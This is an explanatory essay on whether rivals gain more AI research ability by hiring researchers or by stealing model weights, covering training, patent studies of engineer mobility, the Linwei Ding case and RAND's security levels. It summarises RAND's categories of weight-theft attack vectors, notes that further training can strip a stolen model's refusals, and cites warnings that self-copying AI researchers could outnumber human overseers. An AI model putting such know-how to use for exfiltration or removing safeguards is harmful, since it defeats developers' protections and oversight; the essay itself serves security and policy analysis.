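# Copyable AI Researchers: From Poaching Talent to Stealing Model Weights

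## What people, know-how and model weights each carry

AI laboratories are the companies and institutes that build large artificial intelligence models. Each has some research ability, meaning the capacity to work out how to make its next model better than its last. For most of the field's history, this ability rested with researchers, and a rival who wanted it had to hire them. AI models now do part of AI research, so some of the ability is stored in a computer file that anyone with access can copy. This matters to the laboratories, to governments that want to keep or close a lead in AI, and to intelligence services choosing their targets. It raises the question of whether, and when, a rival gains more by stealing the file than by recruiting the people who made it.

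### How training produces weights

Current AI models are neural networks, which consist of layers of small processing units (neurons) joined by connections of differing strength. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a weight as the strength of one such connection. Each neuron multiplies every incoming number by the weight of its connection, adds the products, applies a simple fixed function to the sum and sends the result to the next layer. The model weights are the full set of connection strengths, and a large model has billions of them or more. Changing the weights makes the same network give different answers to the same question.

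Nobody writes the weights by hand. Training usually begins with random values. The training program feeds the network an example, such as a passage of text with the next word hidden, and measures how far the network's guess falls from the right answer. That measure is the loss, L. For each weight w the program then works out whether a slightly higher or lower value would have made the loss smaller, and moves the weight a little in that direction:

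w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here ∂L/∂w is the slope of the loss with respect to that weight, and η is a small number that sets the step size. An algorithm called backpropagation finds the slopes for all the weights in one backward pass through the layers. The program repeats the step over a vast number of examples.

Pre-training, the first and largest stage, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to Bengio and colleagues. Post-training then refines the model, for instance by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones. "Compute" means the chips and computing time used in both stages. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

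That spending produces a file. RAND (2024), an American nonprofit research organisation, estimated in *Securing AI Model Weights* that the weights of a frontier model (one at or near the best capability available at the time) took up terabytes, which a few portable drives can hold. RAND chose to study the weights because they combine everything expensive about a model: the compute, the training data and the improvements in method used in the training run. Anyone without the file has to assemble all of that again to reproduce the model.

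Running a finished model is called inference, and it costs very little compared with training. RAND put the cost of inference at under half a cent per thousand tokens. A token is a fragment of a word, and three words take about four tokens. At that rate, a billion tokens cost less than $5,000, while training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, reportedly cost $78 million. Newer models that write out long chains of intermediate reasoning use far more tokens per answer, so a hard task can cost many times as much as a short reply, but the person running the model still does not pay to create it.

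### Why a copy works as well as the original

A copied weight file contains the same numbers as the original, so it works the same way in the same network. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton (2023) explains that digital computers keep software separate from hardware, which lets one model run on any number of physically different machines. This separation requires a lot of energy and very precise manufacturing. Hinton calls such a model immortal. He contrasts it with a hypothetical low-power analog computer, closer to a brain, that learns by exploiting the quirks of its own circuits. What it learns works only on that machine and is lost when the hardware fails. A younger machine can acquire the knowledge only by imitating the older one's outputs, which Hinton describes as slow and painful.

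Like an analog machine, an experienced researcher cannot be copied, so a laboratory has to hire another or spend years training one. Digital models can be copied, and thousands of copies can study different data and pool what they learn by averaging the changes to their weights. An automated AI researcher, meaning an AI system that does AI research with little or no human help, could be copied and could pool its learning in the same way. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) warns that such systems could copy themselves into a workforce that outnumbers and outpaces its human overseers. Available chips would then limit the number of researchers at work.

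Running a model takes more than its complete weights. According to the definition of an open-weight model in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026), a user also needs the tokenizer (which cuts text into tokens), a full account of the architecture (the layout of the network, fixed before training starts) and enough code to run the model on any input. Developers of open-weight models let anyone download the weights and these other parts, while developers of closed-weight models keep the weights private and sell access over the internet.

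A thief who takes a closed model needs the same parts, plus compute for inference. RAND thought the architecture was harder to protect than the weights, since many employees must know it and one engineer can leave with it memorized. It added that a thief might be able to infer the architecture from the structure of the weights. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, who led the RAND study, said the thief would also need some skill in machine learning. He called these requirements "fairly small potatoes" compared with the cost of producing the weights.

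### Four places where research ability sits

**People.** Researchers carry tacit knowledge, which is skill they cannot fully write down, such as a sense of which experiment is worth running or why a training run has started to go wrong. This knowledge spreads mostly when they teach others or move elsewhere, and it leaves a laboratory when a researcher joins a rival, founds a company or retires.

When a researcher moves to another laboratory, the old one loses that person's working hours and judgment. It keeps the documents and code the person wrote and whatever colleagues picked up. It also keeps the methods the researcher remembers, even after the new laboratory learns them, so a hire is partly a transfer and partly a copy. States can restrict this channel too. Under the United States legal concept of a deemed export, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country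 counts as exporting it to that person's country.

**Algorithmic insights** are techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a second RAND study, sorts them by the stage at which they apply. Some apply before and during training (a new architecture, a better way to clean data), some after training (a low-cost method of refining a finished model), and some at inference (a way to get faster or better answers from the same weights). Their value is easiest to see in the compute they save. For language models evaluated from 2012 to 2023, the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold efficiency gain each year.

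Insights leak easily because many of them are small. The central idea of the transformer, the architecture behind most of today's leading models, can be explained in a short conversation, while a complete custom training pipeline can run to tens of thousands of lines of code. A technique may be stored in source code, a design document, a slide deck and several people's memories, and securing one of these does not protect the others. Outsiders can sometimes work out a technique by watching how a product behaves. After a leak, the original owner still has the insight but no longer has exclusive use of it. How much that matters depends on how soon others would have found the same thing, which could take weeks or years.

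**Internal tooling** is the private code, data pipelines and agent software that a laboratory uses to train models and do research with them. Agent software, or scaffolding, lets a model plan a long task, use other programs and act on what it finds. Without it, a model that could in principle run an experiment cannot start one. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count scaffolding among the algorithmic insights, and the boundary is blurred because any tool has know-how built into it. For theft, the important difference is that tooling is bulky and specific to its setting. An intruder or a departing employee can copy a code repository in an afternoon and leave the original intact, but the recipient probably has to rework much of it because the engineers wrote it for their own chips, data stores and habits.

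**Weights.** The most direct way to steal weights is exfiltration, the movement of stolen data out of the network that holds it. An outside hacker or an employee with access can do this. Theft is harder because the file is large enough for an unusual transfer to stand out, and because most staff can do their jobs through interfaces that let them use the model without reading the full weights. Distillation copies some of a model's abilities without taking the file. A developer trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher), so a rival with only a customer's access can try it.

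Stealing model weights differs most from poaching in that the owner still has a working model afterwards. A laboratory notices when a researcher resigns, but it may learn late or never that its weights were copied. It also cannot take the weights back, since anyone who holds a copy can make more.

### Using a model and building the next one

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues contrast stolen weights with stolen insights. Stolen weights give a thief a capability that works immediately, without further research. A stolen insight doesn't provide a working model, but the thief can apply it to successive generations of models. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a post-training method that uses people's ratings of answers. A rival who had obtained it before publication could have improved every language model it trained from then on, but would have needed enough compute,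 data and engineers to train such models. On this account, certain insights are worth more than any single model because they help a thief build new models rather than only use an existing one.

That holds for a model that answers customers' questions, but less well for one that can do AI research, because using such a model is one way of building the next. Its holder could use it to look for new insights, including some that the original laboratory kept secret. The whole case for treating weights as copyable researchers depends on this ability. The main weakness of the case is that a model that does research badly, or only under close human direction, is still mostly something to use.

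The weights also reveal less about their makers' methods than one might expect. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that they can reveal some of the innovations behind a model. Banerjee is more doubtful in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short personal essay, arguing that a thief would learn the architecture and little else unless the developer had trained the model on its own internal documents, in which case the thief could ask the model about them. Banerjee adds that an attacker able to take the weights has probably taken many of the algorithmic secrets as well.

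### The argument for theft over hiring

Situational Awareness' *lock down the labs*, an essay that Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024, contains an early and blunt version of the claim. Aschenbrenner wrote that a state which stole the weights of an automated AI researcher could begin automating its own AI research immediately, even from far behind. In the same essay he thought the theft of GPT-4 would do China little good, and he ranked the protection of algorithmic secrets as the more urgent task at the time. His claim concerned a kind of model that did not yet exist. Set out as an argument, it has three premises:

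1. AI models hold a large share of a leading laboratory's research ability.
2. A thief can run what it steals, well enough and in enough copies to do research with it.
3. Theft then yields more research ability per unit of effort than hiring does.

If all three are true, a rival that wants research ability should prioritise obtaining the weights over recruiting the people. Laboratories and governments should plan their defences accordingly.

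The premise about research ability does not require full automation. Banerjee imagines an unreleased model that makes AI research five times faster inside the lab that built it. A rival that stole the model and got the same speedup would gain roughly as much as it would from a staff five times as large, on the generous assumption that research speeds up in proportion to headcount. If the multiplier were 1.1, it would gain about as much as it would from a modest round of hiring. The gain also depends on what the rival could have had without stealing. When open-weight models trail the frontier by only a few months, a stolen closed model adds little.

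The thief's ability to run the model depends mostly on compute. Inference for one user takes little, but a research workforce means thousands of copies reasoning for hours, and they need more chips for their experiments. A thief short of chips gets a small part of what the owner gets from the same weights. The developer's controls are a lesser obstacle. Nevo pointed out that customer monitoring does nothing once the thief runs the model on its own machines, and that further training can remove the refusals the developer built in. Tooling may be harder to replace if the model's research performance depends on scaffolding the thief did not take.

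Each additional researcher has to be recruited and paid, and may need a visa, but after one successful theft each additional copy of the model needs only compute. Hiring, however, is usually legal and open, and it seldom provokes retaliation. Researchers also keep learning after they move, while stolen weights don't change unless the thief can train them further.

The difficulty of theft also depends on the defences. RAND grades attackers by operational capacity, from OC1 (amateurs) to OC5 (the most capable states' few top-priority operations), and grades the protection of weights on a matching scale of security levels, SL1 to SL5. A laboratory at SL3 could probably stop criminal syndicates and disgruntled insiders, but only SL5 might plausibly withstand most OC5 operations. The 2026 RAND study adds insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, for algorithmic insights.

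Whether the claim is true therefore depends on the model, the thief and the year. The following sections test its premises against the record. If models hold little of the research ability, a thief gets a good product but still needs researchers. If the thief has too few chips, the value of the stolen file is limited to roughly the share of the work the thief can run. If the laboratory's defences are strong enough, hiring its researchers remains cheaper than stealing its weights.

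## Up to 2023: Knowledge moved when people moved

A company that wants a rival's know-how can read the rival's papers and patents or take apart its products. But papers leave out much of what their writers do by habit, and a finished product doesn't show the failed attempts behind it. Hiring someone who did the work avoids both problems, because that person can answer questions. From the 1990s, economists tried to measure how much knowledge moved this way. Many studied semiconductor companies, whose engineers patented heavily and changed jobs often.

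### Following engineers through their patents

A patent lists its inventors, its owner, and earlier patents related to the invention. When the same engineer appears on one company's patent and later on another's, an economist can infer that the engineer changed jobs. If the new employer's patents then begin to cite the old employer's, the engineer probably brought some knowledge along.

Almeida and Kogut (1999), in *Localization of Knowledge and the Mobility of Engineers in Regional Networks*, tested whether later patents that cited important semiconductor patents came from the same region. Chip companies cluster, so a Californian patent would draw many Californian citations even if nobody learned anything from the neighbours. To allow for this, they compared the citing patents with similar patents that did not cite the originals. Knowledge stayed local only in certain regions, particularly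 Silicon Valley. They also tracked patent holders from firm to firm and found that engineers' moves between local companies helped to explain the pattern. Job moves are unlikely to be the whole cause, since regions with busy job markets also have shared suppliers and old friendships.

Companies learned much more from some hires than from others. Song, Almeida and Wu (2003), in *Learning-by-Hiring*, studied engineers who left American companies for foreign ones. The engineers were more likely to bring knowledge with them when the new employer did not rely heavily on its own past work, when their expertise was far from what the company already knew, and when they worked outside its core field. Moves abroad transferred knowledge about as well as moves within the United States. Company size also seems to matter. Palomeras and Melero (2010), in *Markets for Inventors*, cite earlier work in which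 larger start-ups learned less from their hires. If the same holds in AI, a newcomer gains more from each recruit than an established laboratory does from hiring a close rival's staff.

These comparisons may overstate the effect of hiring, because a company may hire an engineer when it is already moving into that engineer's field, and its citations would then have risen anyway. To address this, *Recruiting for Ideas*, by Singh and Agrawal, compared the change in a company's citations to a recruit's earlier patents after the move with the change for closely matched patents by other inventors. Use of the recruit's earlier inventions rose by about 219%. Almost half of the rise came from recruits building on their own old work, and their role diminished surprisingly little over time. To a large extent, then, the knowledge stayed with the recruit rather than spreading through the company, which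 would presumably lose much of the benefit if the recruit left.

The old employer also gains something. *Should Auld Acquaintance Be Forgot?*, another study of semiconductor firms, found that companies that lost staff became more likely to cite the hiring companies' patents, probably because former colleagues kept talking. A laboratory gets no such benefit when a thief copies its model weights.

Patent citations are a rough measure of how knowledge moves. Alcácer and Gittelman (2006) found that examiners had inserted two-thirds of the citations on the average American patent, so a citation need not mean that the inventor had heard of the earlier work. Companies also keep much of their best know-how secret, and an engineer who moves and stops patenting drops out of the data. Skills that no one can write down, such as a knack for getting a process to work, leave no citation either, so the studies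 probably miss a good part of what people carry. They would miss even more in AI, where researchers mostly share their results in papers and code, or keep them private.

### Non-compete agreements

If knowledge moves with people, laws that keep people from changing employers should slow its spread. A non-compete agreement is a contract that bars an employee from joining or founding a competitor for some time after leaving. American states differ on whether their courts will enforce one. California has refused since 1872, and many writers credit this for how often Silicon Valley workers change jobs.

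Michigan provides better evidence on the effect of non-competes than a comparison of California with other states, which differ from it in many other ways. Michigan had banned non-competes since 1905. In 1985 its legislature repealed the ban, apparently unintentionally, in an antitrust reform that removed a batch of older statutes. Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2009), in *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment*, used patent records to compare inventors in Michigan with inventors in states that continued to refuse enforcement, before and after the change. The rate at which Michigan inventors changed employers fell by about 8% relative to the others, after accounting for upheavals in the car industry. It fell more sharply among inventors whose skills were specific to one company or who worked in a narrow technical field.

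Because the repeal was an accident, it can't have been a response to changes in how often engineers moved. That makes the result more trustworthy than most in this literature. The effect is modest, though, since most of the inventors who would have moved still did.

Cheyre, Klepper and Veloso (2015) doubt that California's ban on non-competes explains why semiconductor inventors changed employers more often in Silicon Valley. They trace much of the extra movement to spinoffs, companies founded by people who had left established ones. These companies drew inventors away even before the industry had clustered in the valley, and the ban may have helped spinoffs form without being necessary. AI has had spinoffs too, such as Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021.

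The Federal Trade Commission tried to ban most non-competes nationally in 2024. A federal judge in Texas struck the rule down before it took effect, and the agency dropped its appeal in 2025. Most of the leading American AI laboratories are in California, where employers already can't stop researchers from immediately taking their general skills to a competitor. Employers can forbid them to take documents, and prosecutors can bring trade secret charges against anyone who does.

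### Why a stolen design was not enough

For a long time, the files were also less useful than the skill. In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories trying to build a new kind of laser and found that none had succeeded from written sources alone. Everyone who got one working had been in contact with someone who already had.

Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi (1995) made the same argument about nuclear weapons in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*. They interviewed bomb designers at the American weapons laboratories. The basic physics was in textbooks, but the computer programs that simulated explosions simplified them, so designers had to judge when to trust a simulation and how far a new design could safely depart from a tested one. Newcomers learned this judgment over years, by working beside experienced designers and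 seeing predictions succeed or fail in test explosions.

MacKenzie and Spinardi also drew evidence from the history of espionage. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945, and the Soviets tested a close copy in August 1949. Even with the design, they took four years, while the Americans had needed about three to get from the start of the Manhattan Project to a working bomb. Britain had scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, but it still took more than five years from its 1947 decision to build a bomb to its first test. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if the last designers retired without training successors, nuclear weapons would in an important sense be uninvented, because a later generation would have to work much of the design out again even with the archives intact.

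The timelines are weaker evidence than they look, because the Soviet project also had to find uranium and build reactors to make plutonium, and many historians think this set the pace. The Livermore laboratory also produced a counterexample in the 1960s, when it asked three young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from unclassified sources. In about three years they produced a credible design, though they never had to build it. Tacit knowledge may therefore be a smaller obstacle to designing something than to making it work.

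### Running a skill without learning it

Soviet physicists and engineers could not use Fuchs's papers until they had learned to do what the papers described. Stolen model weights may avoid this step, because the thief doesn't have to acquire the skill. If a model can find the fault in a failing training program, a thief can use it to do so without knowing how to look for the fault or how the original laboratory trained the model to find it. The weights can contain even a skill as tacit as a bomb designer's judgment.

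Stealing a model gets around this limit only under certain conditions. A thief gets the model's skills but not what the laboratory's engineers remember about why a past training run went wrong. Someone also has to tell the model's good proposals from its bad ones, which a group with no researchers may be unable to do. Tacit knowledge would then be an obstacle again when the group chooses what to do next. The better the model's own judgment, the less this matters.

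### States as recruiters

Governments acted on the older view that acquiring knowledge meant acquiring the people who had it. After the Second World War, the United States recruited some 1,600 German scientists, engineers and technicians under Operation Paperclip. In October 1946 the Soviet Union took more than 2,000 specialists from its occupation zone, giving them little or no choice. China's best-known gain was Qian Xuesen, a rocket engineer trained in the United States, who left in the 1950s after becoming a target of the anti-communist campaigns there. He went on to help develop China's first satellite and its long-range missiles.

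Modern recruitment programmes mostly use money. China's Thousand Talents Plan, which began in 2008, offered scientists abroad salaries, research funds and laboratories in return for full-time or part-time work in China, and cities and districts set up their own programmes. According to a 2019 US Senate subcommittee report, the national plan had recruited about 7,000 people by 2017. The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) against the Google engineer Linwei Ding describes such programmes as incentives for researchers to transmit to China the knowledge they gained from work elsewhere.

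Joining a talent plan is not in itself a crime, and many countries, including the United States, compete for foreign scientists. Shi, Liu and Wang (2023) found that the branch of China's Thousand Talents Plan for younger researchers drew strong scientists but seldom the very best. Those who returned then published more papers as senior author than similar scientists who stayed abroad, mainly because they had bigger teams and more money. A recruit's output depended on the team and funding the new employer provided, much as the output of a stolen model depends on the thief's chips.

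The American response went badly at first. From 2018 the Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that also prosecuted academics of Chinese origin. The Wire China recounts that most of those cases failed. Rights groups objected, and the Biden administration ended the initiative in 2022. Scientists have continued to return to China, especially in AI since 2025. The department had a much stronger case when it arrested an engineer who had demonstrably copied files from a leading AI company.

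### The Linwei Ding case

Ding's conduct had elements of both poaching and theft. He was using his experience to look for a job in China, as any engineer might, while copying his employer's documents.

He joined Google in 2019 and worked on software that lets large numbers of graphics chips (GPUs) run AI jobs together in its data centres. The Wire China reports that from 2021 a recruiter put him in touch with six Chinese companies, with little success. One thought he had too little experience in GPU development. After a later interview, another said that Google's engineers may not adapt well elsewhere because Google builds so much of its own infrastructure, a concern consistent with research on tacit knowledge.

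In May 2022 Ding spoke to the chairman of Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi Technology, a start-up that was looking for a chief technology officer. On 21 May, according to the indictment, he began uploading confidential files to a personal account. Rongshu offered him the job in June at 100,000 yuan a month, about $14,800. In August the chairman asked him to brief the company's engineers on Google's internal library and asked whether any confidentiality rules applied. Ding, who still worked at Google and was copying its documents, replied that the rules covered the documents but not the knowledge of someone who had left the job.

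His method was simple. He pasted material from Google's internal pages into the notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded those. A member of Google's security team testified that the pasting stripped out the authors' identifiers and folder names that the monitoring software relied on. By May 2023 he had uploaded more than 1,000 files. The indictment sorts the trade secrets among them into seven categories, which cover:

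- the design of Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, and of the machines built around them
- the software that manages TPUs and divides work among them
- Google's GPU machines and the software that connects them
- a custom network card and its software, which move data quickly between machines

Ding took descriptions of how to build and run the computers Google uses to train its models, not model weights. Any recipient would have needed engineers, chips and a good deal of time to use the descriptions.

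A venture firm in China rejected a plan from Ding and the chairman because it left out too many technical points. According to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026), prosecutors later told the jury that Ding uploaded more documents when investors asked for more. He left Rongshu in spring 2023 and founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. It joined MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up programme, which took a 7% stake. A company document from that November proposed to replicate Google's computing platform, upgrade it and adapt it to conditions in China. In December he applied to a talent programme in Shanghai, promising to help China reach an international level of computing power.

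Google's systems caught very little of this. In early December 2023, its security staff noticed a batch of new uploads and called Ding. He was in China, while a colleague in California scanned his badge at the office door. Ding said he wasn't leaving Google and signed a statement that he had deleted everything, and the investigator closed the case. Google found the earlier uploads only at the end of the month, after someone outside the company told it about his presentation to investors in Beijing. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before his one-way flight to Beijing.

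A federal grand jury first charged Ding with four counts of trade secret theft, as Tucker (2024) reported that March in *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese firms*. The superseding indictment of February 2025 raised this to seven and added seven counts of economic espionage, a more serious crime that requires the thief to intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government or its agents. Ding argued that the espionage law could not apply because no government had sponsored him. Courthouse News reported that Judge Vince Chhabria rejected the argument because the statute does not require sponsorship.

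At the trial in January 2026, the two sides disagreed about what the documents were worth. The prosecution's experts said they would let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process" for a supercomputer that Google had spent over ten years developing. Steve Novak, an expert for the defence, found it very implausible that anyone could replicate even parts of the system from the 105 documents in dispute. The defence added that more than 160,000 Google employees could open many of the documents, and that Ding had never used, transferred or tried to sell any. Prosecutors offered no evidence that he had opened his notes again after uploading them.

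The jury took about three hours to convict Ding on all 14 counts. In the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, an FBI official called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges. On 20 August, Judge Chhabria threw out the seven espionage counts for lack of evidence but let the theft convictions stand, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported. The copying named in the charges had ended in April 2023, and Ding's dealings with state bodies began the following autumn. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the judge as writing that those dealings suggested only that Ding had by then "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government". Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After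 IP Theft Trial* quotes him calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

Chhabria also found that Ding had never built a product from the documents and seemed incapable of getting his company off the ground. According to MLex (2026), Ding's lawyers cited this finding when they asked for three months of home confinement. The case doesn't prove that stolen documents are useless without the people who wrote them. Zhisuan had two full-time employees and was about three months old when the FBI arrived, so nobody knows what a well-funded company with experienced chip engineers would have done with the same files.

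On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). Ding is appealing. In October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three investment vehicles connected with MiraclePlus (China Money Network, *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets*, 2026). Americans may no longer buy significant amounts of the five entities' shares or debt. The department acted under a January 2023 law targeting people who commit or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets, and Ding's theft convictions had survived.

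## 2023 and 2024: Model weights become an espionage target

Linwei Ding took design documents from Google, not its models. Between the spring of 2023 and the summer of 2024, companies and officials came to see AI models as an obvious target too. Most of them worried that a thief would misuse a stolen model, for instance to develop biological weapons. The fear that a thief might use the model as a researcher became prominent only towards the end of this period, and the best-known person to raise it thought that other secrets needed protection sooner.

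### Leaks, promises and doubts

The first well-known leaks of model weights did not involve espionage. In March 2023 someone posted the weights of Llama, a language model close to the frontier that Meta was sharing with researchers. In January 2024 an employee at a customer of the French start-up Mistral uploaded one of Mistral's stronger models. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that neither company had guarded its weights closely. Meta gave Llama to almost anyone who asked, and Mistral's chief executive joked that the uploader might consider crediting the company.

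In July 2023 seven American AI companies made voluntary promises to the Biden administration, set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). They agreed to treat unreleased weights as core intellectual property, limit access to staff whose jobs required it, and run programmes to detect insider threats. The promises covered only models more powerful than any then on the market. According to GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a commentary from a British research centre, the head of the National Security Agency and the US cyberspace ambassador had both warned that adversaries such as China might try to steal leading companies' models.

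The same month, Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) recommended that no employee keep standing access to critical systems. Anyone who needed access would ask a colleague, give a reason and receive it for a limited time. Anthropic wanted this rule for every system involved in developing a frontier model, and it asked governments and laboratories to protect the research behind the models as well as the weights.

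An executive order followed in October, requiring companies to tell the government who held the weights of their most powerful models and how they protected those weights. President Trump rescinded it on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes.

By the end of 2023, Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer, was spending almost half his time protecting one file, which held the company's model weights. He told VentureBeat, in *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, that the company worried less about losing intellectual property than about what someone irresponsible might do with the model. Others thought the worry was misplaced. William Falcon, who ran the software company Lightning AI, said it was too late to stop weights from spreading,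 because people knew how to train models and could download good ones for free. A group of Stanford and Princeton researchers found little evidence that open models added much risk beyond that posed by closed models and older technologies.

Those objections apply to models that anyone can already match. Clinton agreed that the open models of the day were not the main danger. A closed model is worth guarding to the extent that it can do something open models can't.

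### How RAND estimated the threat

RAND released an interim version of *Securing AI Model Weights* in 2023 and the final version in May 2024. It focused on weights partly because of their cost. RAND also thought a laboratory had a better chance of protecting its weights than its training data, much of which comes from public sources.

The team listed 38 ways to get at the weights, which RAND calls attack vectors, in nine categories:

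- running unauthorised code on the laboratory's machines
- compromising existing credentials, such as passwords
- undermining the access control system itself
- bypassing the main security system altogether
- attacks specific to AI, which include distillation
- gaining access to data or networks by unusual means, such as eavesdropping
- reaching buildings or equipment without permission
- attacking the supply chain, meaning the outside products and services a laboratory relies on
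- human intelligence, which covers bribery, extortion and the planting of job candidates

Planting a candidate is poaching in reverse. Instead of hiring a researcher away, a state gets its own person hired by the laboratory.

RAND included an attack vector if its researchers found a real attack that had used it, or if enough experts vouched for it. To estimate which attackers could use each vector, RAND consulted the 32 experts it had interviewed, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies. The experts rated each type of attacker from 1 (unlikely to succeed) to 5 (likely), assuming the victim was an average technology company with only basic security. RAND then asked them for objections to the draft scores and held workshops where they could argue in person.

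The published scores represent roughly the middle of expert opinion. Some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers, and most commented on only a minority of the vectors. RAND overruled experts who called an attack infeasible for a type of attacker that had already carried it out. The scores also overstate the chance of a complete theft, because RAND counted an attack as successful if it brought the thief closer to the weights, even when other defences remained.

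### Five attackers and five levels of defence

Nevo gave Rodriguez and Harris typical figures for each of RAND's five classes of attacker, OC1 to OC5. The table lists these figures beside the security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should mostly stop | One operation | Main additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multi-factor login, regular software updates, limits on access to sensitive files |
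| SL2 | OC2: professionals looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights kept on servers under encryption, monitoring of copies, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | OC3: criminal syndicates and insiders | Dozens of people, up to $1 million, or one employee with access | Interfaces that make copying hard, approval by several people, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of defence |
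| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading state agencies | Hundreds of people, up to $10 million | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption during use, four independent layers |
| SL5 | OC5: the few top-priority operations of the most capable states | Perhaps thousands of people and $1 billion | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, protection fit for Top Secret material, eight independent layers |

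SL3 means security that would probably stop an OC3 attacker. The measures RAND lists for each level are its estimate of the minimum needed to reach that level, so a company could adopt every SL3 measure and still fall short of SL3.

SL3 is the first level to include insiders as a threat, and Nevo used arithmetic to show why they are hard to guard against. Suppose a chief executive is 98% sure of each of 50 employees, and all 50 can read the full weights. If the risks are independent, the chance that nobody leaks the file is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. With ten such employees it rises to 82%. A laboratory can reduce access from 50 people to ten without stopping the other 40 from working if it gives them interfaces for experimenting on a model without reading out its weights.

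Independent layers help for a similar reason. An attacker who beats each layer with probability *q* beats *n* layers with probability *qⁿ*. If *q* is 50%, the attacker gets through two layers on a quarter of attempts and eight on about 0.4%, but if *q* is 90%, the attacker gets through all eight on 43% of attempts. Nevo thought some governments might be that strong, because they can stockpile dozens of zero-days (software flaws the maker doesn't know about). China requires organisations that operate there to report the flaws they find to the government.

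Limits on outgoing data slow the theft of model weights because the files are large, but they do almost nothing to protect a technique that fits on one page. At 100 megabytes a second, a two-terabyte file can be copied out in under six hours. At one megabyte a second it takes 23 days, which gives the security team a chance to notice. RAND's experts disagreed about this measure. Some thought it extremely useful and cheap, while others thought it useless and a serious burden on ordinary work. Anthropic later adopted bandwidth limits, along with two-person authorisation, as part of its ASL-3 standard, the set of protections it applies to more dangerous models.

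The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the highest levels. Some thought SL3 measures would stop anybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Nevo rejected both extremes, because known breaches had defeated standard industry practice and states had failed to get some secrets they badly wanted. Little evidence exists to show which position between the extremes is right, since states hide their best operations. Several of RAND's national security interviewees said that most of the top-level attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND also did not test its benchmarks by attacking systems built to meet them. The upper half of the scale therefore rests on informed opinion, and nearly half of the people who gave it worked for companies that would have to pay for the measures.

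In its summary, RAND listed urgent steps that frontier laboratories had not fully taken, such as keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems and giving fewer people access. Most of these steps would take about a year. RAND judged that no laboratory could yet protect a model that interacts with the internet against the most capable states, and that the missing technology might take five years to develop. RAND's later study, *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, is more optimistic about running a model in isolation. The study argues that builders could make a highly secure data centre now with proven technology, if the operators accept limited connectivity, fixed software and tight physical access. Those limits might suit a defence ministry but would be hard to combine with a public chatbot.

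### What the company ratings of 2024 meant

RAND did not grade individual companies, so readers looked for grades in the companies' own documents. In May 2024, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* set out security levels from 0 to 4. Level 0, labeled "status quo", consisted of standard industry controls such as multi-factor login. Level 1 corresponded roughly to RAND's third level, and level 4 to its fifth.

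Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, took the label as an admission that Google DeepMind, which he thought might have the best security of any AI laboratory, was at level 0. *DeepMind's "Frontier Safety Framework" is weak and unambitious* interprets the label the same way, though its writer had expected level 2 or 3. This reading is natural, but the framework describes a baseline and doesn't include an audit of Google's systems, which may have exceeded that baseline in places.

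*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), by a researcher at GovAI, explains that Google DeepMind raised its recommended security standard for models with dangerous misuse potential in April 2026. The standard went from SL2 to "SL2+", which adds defences against insiders and well-funded non-state groups.

The 2024 framework also linked theft to automated research. Google DeepMind set one threshold at a model that could significantly accelerate AI research, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress. A higher threshold was a model that could fully automate AI research at a fraction of the cost of human labour. The company warned that such a model could let anyone with enough computing power quickly reach other dangerous capabilities.

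### Aschenbrenner's order of priorities

The next month, Aschenbrenner focused on the same danger in his essay in Situational Awareness. He argued that laboratories must protect both their model weights and their algorithmic secrets, and that the secrets needed protection first.

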